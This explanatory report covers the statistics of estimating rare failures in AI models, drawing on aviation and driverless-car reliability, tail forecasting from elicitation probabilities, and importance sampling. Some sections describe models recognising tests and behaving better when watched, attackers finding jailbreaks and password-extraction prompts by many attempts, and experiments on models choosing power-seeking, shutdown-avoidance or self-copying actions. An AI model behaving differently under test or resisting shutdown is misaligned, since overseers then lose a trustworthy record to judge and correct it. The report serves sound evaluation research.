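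Showing that a failure will probably never happen is harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any failure in n uses is below 5 per cent, a developer needs about 58 × n tests with no failures.

Running three billion tests is physically possible. If each run took ten seconds and 10,000 ran at once, they would take about five weeks, and at one cent per run they would cost $30 million. Finding and grading three billion realistic items would be harder. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, and one that raises a false alarm once in a million runs would produce 3,000 alarms for people to check. Evaluators therefore try to learn more from fewer runs, for example by extrapolating from graded risks, as Jones and colleagues do, or by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur.

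### Software for aircraft

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce its first failure. Butler and Finelli add that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

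They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In data on six programs, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued far beyond the data, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The exception is a system that receives inputs infrequently but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Widely used AI models are the opposite case. A model used a billion times a day reaches three billion runs in three days, so its use in deployment soon exceeds the number of runs in any earlier test.

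Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance that the next t hours will also be free of failures. More generally, after m tests without a failure, the chance that the next n uses will all succeed is m/(m + n). After 10,000 such tests, the chance of a billion uses without a failure is therefore about 1 in 100,000.

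Littlewood and Strigini also explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Programmers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are mostly rare. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

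Aviation and other industries went ahead without statistical proof, relying on rules for how companies develop and check software, on backups and on simple designs. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design a critical system from the start so that mathematical proof is feasible, with few interacting components. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

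### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applies the zero-failure formula to cars. Its benchmark is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

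A test needs more miles once deaths occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that self-driving cars are 20 per cent safer than people, if they are. More common harms require far fewer miles. People have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars at least match the human rate.

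A critic on a safety mailing list objected that a fleet of 100 cars was an arbitrary choice, since 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked how to justify putting large numbers of cars on the road, while the critic's calculation assumes they are already there.

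Car makers, like aircraft makers, combine several kinds of evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of selected scenarios, pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as they learn. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the standards since developed for such evidence. Under ISO 26262, for example, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a company limits the harm while the evidence is weakest by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as miles without failures accumulate.

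The driving data that Kalra and Paddock lacked now exist. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, just under the 275 million in the RAND calculation. This doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths and a car that stays the same. Waymo's headline figures also count fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes in that combined category, compared with 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

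Three crashes are enough for an informative comparison. With three events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, so if the benchmark of 58 is right, Waymo's rate is at most about 13 per cent of the human one. The benchmark is the less certain part of the comparison. Waymo says there is no perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

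Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large advantage for a broader class of crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles, reports that the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower than for human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, so a good average in one city did not carry over unchanged to the other.

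These results support the technology. They also support Kalra and Paddock's argument, because nearly all the evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo calls the data retrospective and judges whether its cars are ready by a safety case, a structured argument that combines many kinds of evidence.

### Why the bound can fail for AI models

The rule of three assumes independent tests that resemble real use. An AI evaluation can break this assumption in several ways, and each can make the true bound much weaker than 3/m. The table shows illustrative cases, all with 10,000 clean tests:

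| Situation | Failure rate the test cannot exclude | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests drawn from real use | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100 templates with 100 variants each, where all variants of a template pass or fail together | 3% | 30 million |
| One kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 tests but 1 in 100 uses | 1% | 10 million |
| The model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those | 0.3% | 3 million |

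**Similar items.** Test designers often write a few templates and fill in different names, places or products. If the model fails either on every variant of a template or on none, 100 variants give no more information than one. A developer who uses 100 templates has then run only 100 independent tests, however many variants each template has, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/100.

Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Suppose that a faulty template causes failures in only a tenth of its variants. Testing a hundred variants will almost certainly reveal the fault, so the clean record still limits faulty templates to 3 per cent of the total, and the overall failure rate to 0.3 per cent. If a faulty template causes failures in one variant in 100, the bound on the overall rate is about 0.05 per cent, close to the value for independent tests. The developer can't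 tell from a clean record which of these cases applies, because estimating how failures cluster requires some failures. The same problem arises with driverless cars, where Salako and Muhammad point out that a safety monitor's successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

**Shared failures.** Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, an outside event such as a change to a popular website makes the model fail in 30 per cent of its uses. The long-run failure rate is 0.03 per cent, the same as in the first row of the table, but 300 million failures occur on that one day and none on the other 999, rather than 300,000 every day.

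If a failure occurs on only one day in 1,000, a developer who runs all 10,000 tests on a single day will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. For failures that depend on the day, 10,000 tests on one day count as one test. Showing that bad days are no more common than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, unless the developer can recreate the conditions that cause the failure.

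Shared weaknesses also make it less reliable to check one model with another. If two models each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all failures come from the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and each model independently fails on a tenth of those. Each still fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent. Two copies of the same model could fail together even more often.

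**Chosen inputs.** A test with no failures gives little evidence about kinds of request that it hardly included. In the third row of the table, a test of 10,000 items contains one request of the rare kind on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The model could therefore fail on every such request and still pass. After the test, these requests could become more common because someone sends them deliberately. Ordinary users can also make them more common without meaning to, for instance when a new product brings in a different group of customers.

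A test with no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate for randomly drawn requests, but that bound doesn't apply to requests an attacker has selected because they work. Jones and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak that appears useless after thousands of attempts but works within a million. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000, an attacker who makes 300,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or publish the successful prompt, which may work far more often than once in 100,000 times.

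The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly tell tests from deployment, and they may behave differently when they do. If a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other (1 − r) × m tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The bound becomes 3/((1 − r) × m), and if the model recognises every test, there is no bound.

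If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the original bound still holds, but a developer needs evidence of that. Counting the tests in which the model mentions being tested isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either. With r at 99 per cent, a million tests without a failure provide as much evidence as 10,000 that the model takes for real use.

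These problems can also combine. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the templates in the second row of the table, about ten useful tests remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent.

### Confidence from outside the test

The calculations so far have used only the system's test record. Engineers object that this is unrealistic, because they also know how they built the system, and that knowledge can justify more confidence than the number of tests alone.

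Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much such knowledge helps for driverless cars. Before any road test, engineers might be 90 per cent confident that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, thoroughly checked subsystem can always bring it to a safe stop, but have no firm view about the remaining 10 per cent. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which means that, of all the sets of starting beliefs that fit these statements, they use the one that gives the least reassuring result.

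In the least reassuring case, the car either just meets its goal or is barely worse than a human driver. The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its goal, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If p is the human death rate per mile, n clean miles multiply the odds by roughly e^(pn), so the car needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

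Applying the same method to an AI model shows how much the result depends on the starting confidence. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that a failure occurs less than once in 100 billion uses and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it occurs less than once in a billion. About 755 million clean tests would be enough, instead of three billion. But 10,000 clean tests would multiply the odds by only 1.00001, which leaves the confidence at 90 per cent. Strigini makes the same point about airliners, where flights before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already claimed.

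The dispute is therefore about what could justify the initial 90 per cent. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, and this assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

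For AI models, the best candidates for ruling out a failure without exhaustive testing are limits outside the model. If an agent has no password for a company's payment system, engineers can examine the access controls directly, without predicting the model's answer to every possible request. This works for failures that require a particular permission or tool. It helps much less with harmful advice, where the failure is the text itself. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers cannot yet prove that machine-learning software has a correct design.

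Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by braking needlessly. They find that if the log shows only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log conservatively. AI evaluations that record only "pass" or "fail" discard similar information.

Updates also reduce the value of past tests. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives new software after completing its 69 million clean miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent confident, it needs another 19 million. If they are only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did, because they are less sure that the change did no harm than they were of the original design.

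## Forecasting rare failures from the worst results seen in testing

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. If a model answers one prompt dangerously 1 per cent of the time and another never, both prompts will usually pass. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, showed in 2025 how evaluators can use this difference to forecast rare failures, by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolating from the prompts that come closest. Some researchers forecast longevity records in much the same way, from deaths after 110 instead of life expectancy.

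### A probability for each prompt

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by running the prompt many times and counting the failures. This works for any failure a grader can recognise, but measuring a probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of runs.

When the failure is a particular piece of text, evaluators can calculate its probability directly. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. This takes one pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a trillion. But it covers only one wording, and the model could give the same information in many others.

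### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

A straight line drawn through probabilities would eventually rise above 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, 1 per cent becomes −1.5, 50 per cent becomes 0.4 and 99 per cent becomes 4.6. The scores have no upper or lower limit, so any point on an extended line converts back into a valid probability.

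The method then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. In extreme-value theory terms, this sets the shape parameter ξ of the scores to zero instead of estimating it. That makes the forecast steadier, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail bends. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by the results.

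Suppose an evaluator measures 999 prompts and finds these ten highest elicitation probabilities:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Assumed share of prompts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | −1.49 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.35% | −1.73 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.25% | −1.79 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.16% | −1.86 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.09% | −1.95 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.08% | −1.96 | 6 in 1,000 |
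| 7 | 0.055% | −2.02 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 0.04% | −2.06 | 8 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 0.035% | −2.07 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.03% | −2.09 | 10 in 1,000 |

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives ln S = −3.84ψ − 12.71. To find Q(100,000), the elicitation probability that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds, the evaluator sets S to 1/100,000. Then ln S is −11.51, so ψ is −0.31 and Q(100,000) is about 26 per cent. The same line gives 8 per cent for 10,000 prompts and 47 per cent for a million.

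The ten probabilities add up to 0.023, so running each of these prompts once would produce no failure about 98 per cent of the time. An evaluator using pass-or-fail grades would probably see no failures and, by the rule of three, could conclude only that 100,000 uses should produce fewer than about 300 failures. If the line is right, those uses would produce about five, and the riskiest prompt among them would fail about a quarter of the time.

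That extra precision depends heavily on a few numbers. If the riskiest prompt in the test had an elicitation probability of 0.5 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 26 to 15 per cent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on ten scores are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

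The line also gives two other measures of risk. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 1.35 million would cause a failure more often than not. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

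### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 hazardous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts about each substance. The researchers drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

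The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The hits and misses mean little by themselves, because many of the probabilities were minute. A "failure" in this test meant producing one exact sentence, and the plotted probabilities go as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, an error of a factor of ten, or even a million, would make no practical difference.

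A smaller experiment came closer to practical use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale word. They made forecasts only for substances where an initial check had found no prompt that produced harmful answers more than half the time. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three.

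In some cases in the experiment, every test prompt produced a failure less than half the time, but at least one deployment prompt did so more than half the time. Developers would particularly want to know about these cases. The forecast correctly warned of 75 per cent of them, but missed the rest even though the deployment sets were at most 100 times the size of the test sets.

### The same forecast from the average

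To find out how much the tail itself contributes, Jones and colleagues made a second set of forecasts from the same data. For this baseline, they assumed that the scores followed a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and calculated the expected maximum of n draws from it. The baseline uses every prompt in the test, whereas the tail line uses ten.

In this table, an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

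| Forecast | Tail line | Mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: error for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: forecasts of the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Harmful information: error for the share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: error for the chance of any failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: forecasts of the worst prompt that were too low | 24% | about 90% |
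| Misaligned choices: error for the share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The direction of the errors matters most for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The baseline underestimated the worst case 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the tail line, and its underestimates tended to be larger. When forecasting the share of prompts above a threshold, the baseline was off by an average of 3.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,500.

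Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the baseline's error for the worst prompt by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the tail line. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of the mean and spread, but ordinary prompts determine both. Under a normal curve, going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 raises the expected maximum by only about 1.1 standard deviations, regardless of the real tail's shape.

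This is direct evidence against using averages to predict the worst cases of AI models. It doesn't rule out every inference from an average, because part of the error came from assuming a normal curve, and a heavier-tailed curve with the same mean and spread would have given higher forecasts. But someone who knows only the mean and spread can't tell which curve is right. The baseline also had more information than most published evaluations offer, since it used the mean and standard deviation of graded scores, not just a pass rate.

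### Misaligned choices

In the second group of tests, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between analysing data for existing policies and creating new policies. Choosing to create new policies counts as seeking power.

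The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions with which a company adapts a model to its product. They generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, 15 tones and several levels of detail. They wanted to know whether an ordinary prompt, such as one for a legal or medical assistant, would make the model choose the misaligned answer when none in a small test had done so.

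On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05 for the tail line and 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was narrower when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when forecasting is most useful. In those cases, the error was 0.14 for the tail line and 0.18 for the baseline.

The two methods did about equally well when each score summarised ten questions instead of one. One likely reason is that averaging brings a distribution closer to the normal curve that the baseline assumes. Even then, the baseline underestimated the worst case about 80 per cent of the time.

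These tests show that the approach isn't limited to attacks, but the tests are artificial. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

### Why the forecast usually comes out too high

The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model would find the worst prompt for a given budget. In that experiment too they noticed a slight overestimate, which grew with the distance of the extrapolation. The forecasts gave the right answer in 63 per cent of the 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79 per cent when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

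*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains the overestimate by splitting the forecast error into parts. The first part, called the rank term, would exist even if the tail were perfectly straight. It arises because the method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 level. That score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and is typically (by geometric mean) about one in 1,780. The method treats the tenth-highest score as a one-in-100 level, which is nearly right, since its true rarity is typically about one in 105.

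The method therefore makes the top scores look more common than they are, so scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they really do. Jones and colleagues also fit the line by minimising errors in rarity instead of errors in score, which makes the rise look even steeper. Extending the line then multiplies the error.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment with 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, this bias alone makes the average forecast fit a deployment about 2.7 times as large as the actual one. In the worked example, their formula implies that a forecast for 100,000 prompts would on average fit a deployment of more than 400,000. They also derive corrections that remove the average bias exactly, but no correction can remove the random error, because a sample's highest scores are partly luck.

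A developer can't rely on an overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. It can also disappear, because the second part of the error, the curvature term, can have either sign. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the scores rise more slowly than the line and the forecast is too high, while a heavier tail makes the forecast too low.

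### When the test misses a rare component

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can go wrong, because many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above that layer don't show the drop.

The equivalent for a model is a rare component, a small group of situations in which failure is common. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works at least half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such prompts, while 100,000 uses would contain about ten. If the test contained none, its ten highest scores would all come from ordinary prompts. The evaluator in the worked example would forecast a worst case of 26 per cent, but the true figure would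 be 50 per cent or more.

Schwarzer and Niekum call this part of the error the occupancy term, and it always pushes the forecast down. A better formula would not help, because no method that uses only a model's scores on common prompts can predict its scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them. The Venezuelan rainfall record may have misled analysts for the same reason.

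Jones and colleagues' tests were unlikely to expose this problem, because one model wrote all the prompts about a substance from one set of instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

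One forecast from 250 test prompts to 2,050 deployment prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 such sets had worse underestimates.

Other features of the same conversations had different tails. Schwarzer and Niekum examined the replies' length, toxicity as rated by software, chance of an offensive first word, and predictability of wording. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts for all four were too high on average, because the highest values levelled off near an upper limit. For a fifth measure, the total unpredictability of the words in a reply, the typical forecast was too low.

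Forecasts of the chance of an offensive first word were too low with small test sets of toxic prompts and too high with a larger test set drawn from a broader group of prompts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method's usual bias will hold for a new kind of failure, or even for the same failure in a different collection of prompts.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If the shape of the tail depends on the model, developers could improve forecasts by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this with a training procedure that repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. Each time, it forecasts the deployment results from the test results and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

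A model can become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In an early run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising the risk of failure on a prompt.

In the first of two main experiments, the researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, never to reveal a password, then sent it prompts designed to extract the password. About one prompt in 300 contained a far more effective attack found by computer search. A test set of 44 prompts usually included none of these attacks, while the deployment set of 891 usually included at least one. This setup deliberately made the original forecast too low.

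Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and so the error itself almost eightfold, on passwords that were not in the training data. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

The second experiment used an agent that moves through a small grid to reach a goal. About one layout in 650 was full of traps. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it 15-fold. The new training did better only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts, when the reductions were 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

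The password result is less useful than it sounds, because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer who could reduce a real danger that much would hardly need a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tested a version that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where 33 of 40 sets improved. These gains are modest, but the model still behaves much as it did before.

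Training against a measurement may also make it less informative. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password a few words later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a larger model, the original and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. That is reassuring for this game, but a developer would need a similar check for every kind of failure.

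The training also requires scores for large deployment sets, which developers lack. These sets must include the rare component, or the model never learns from it. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer has many related tasks and needs to make repeated forecasts from small tests.

### How far the evidence reaches

Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. Their largest deployment sets were small enough to test directly, so they could check their forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with "only slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, at least twice the range they checked, though the extra distance looks short on a logarithmic scale. With each further tenfold increase, the tail could bend or a new component could appear.

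They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. They suggest that developers could build test sets from past usage or a small trial, but admit that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail, so showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average is not enough to justify a forecast of rare failures.

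The evidence on Anthropic's own models comes from Claude 3 and 3.5, which are several generations old. Schwarzer and Niekum found no trend with size among the open models they tested, but none of those was a frontier model. Newer models also work as agents on tasks that last for hours. Measuring an elicitation probability for such a task could require hundreds of long runs, and the shortcut of calculating it from token probabilities doesn't apply when many sequences of actions lead to the same harm.

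Later researchers have used parts of the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured the risk of 7,725 prompts (309 requests, each worded 25 ways). Scores on 30 per cent of the prompts gave a reliable estimate of the chance that the worst of the remaining prompts would exceed various levels of harm. This supports the use of graded probabilities, but it is an easy test of extrapolation because the remaining prompts were only a little more than twice as numerous as those used for the estimate. The test was even easier if different wordings of the same request fell into both groups.

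*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise way to measure very small elicitation probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to the forecast. This could reduce the cost of testing and the noise in the ten highest scores, but the test could still lack a rare component.

Examples of developers using this kind of extrapolation are harder to find. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common behaviours will be by simulating deployment with realistic prompts, but the estimates become imprecise when the behaviours are rare enough. Extrapolating from the highest scores could in principle estimate how common those rarer behaviours will be.

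Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, which would avoid some of these limits. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real use and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The prompts would then come from the right distribution, and the developer would need to forecast only a little beyond the data already collected. The developer would still have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, since a forecast for one kind of failure does not cover kinds that nobody thought to score.

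## Estimating rare failures by sampling them more often

Jones and colleagues' forecasts extend a line past the data. A developer can avoid some of this extrapolation by sampling failures often enough to count them, then correcting the estimate for the increased failure rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and physicists and financial engineers used it long before anyone applied it to language models.

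### Counting each failure as less than one

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt dangerously with probability p = 1 in a million. With plain sampling, the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np) after N draws. Estimating p to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million draws, and getting the first dangerous answer takes a million on average.

Now suppose the developer also has a substitute model that gives dangerous answers 10 per cent of the time, and that each dangerous answer is 100,000 times as likely as under the original model. The developer draws answers from the substitute and counts each dangerous one as 1/100,000 of a failure. Of 900 draws, about 90 will be dangerous, so the estimated failure rate is (90 / 100,000) / 900, or one in a million. The count of 90 typically varies by about nine either way, so the error is again 10 per cent, but with 900 draws instead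 of 100 million.

In general, the estimate is the average over all draws x of

[P(x) / S(x)] × h(x)

Here P(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, S(x) is its probability under the substitute, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The developer can calculate the weight P(x)/S(x) without knowing p, because P(x) and S(x) are each the product of the answer's token probabilities under that model. If the substitute can produce every failure that the original can, the estimate is right on average.

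An ideal substitute would give only dangerous answers, in the same relative proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would be enough to estimate p. But building that substitute requires knowing p, so researchers have to use an approximation.

### When the substitute misses a kind of failure

A real substitute makes some failures much more common than others. In this example, the original model still fails once in a million answers, but in two different ways:

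| Kind of failure | Probability under the original | Probability under the substitute | Weight | Expected number in 900 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000001 | 90 |
| B | 9 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 90 | 0.000009 |

The 900 draws will almost certainly contain no failures of kind B, so the developer will estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low. About once in 110,000 repetitions, a B failure will turn up and push the estimate to 10 per cent, which is 100,000 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, but they don't help a developer who runs it once. Reducing the error to 10 per cent with this substitute would take about 8.1 billion draws, 81 times as many as plain sampling.

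The 900 draws don't reveal the problem, because all the observed failures have the same weight, just as they would with a good substitute. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own method, which uses the observed weights to guide the search for a substitute but can't use them to confirm that the substitute covers every kind of failure.

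Mixing in draws from the original model helps only partly. If half the draws came from it, no weight could exceed 2, so the extreme overestimates would disappear. But 900 draws would still have a 99.96 per cent chance of containing no B failures.

Long answers make the weights harder to control, because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply. If the probabilities differ by 1 per cent at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is off by a factor of about 21,000.

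### Unusual prompts and unusual answers

A model might have a failure rate of one in a million because one prompt in a million makes it fail every time, or because every prompt makes it fail once in a million answers. The developer has to try many different prompts to find the first kind of failure, but can find the second by repeating a single prompt. Real models combine the two, and a method designed for one kind can miss the other.

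Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and studied rare inputs. They fed random inputs to small models that always chose the most probable next token, and estimated how often that token would be a particular rare one. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the token, did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

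This works only if the search succeeds. For targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that the search often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and the estimate then falls to zero.

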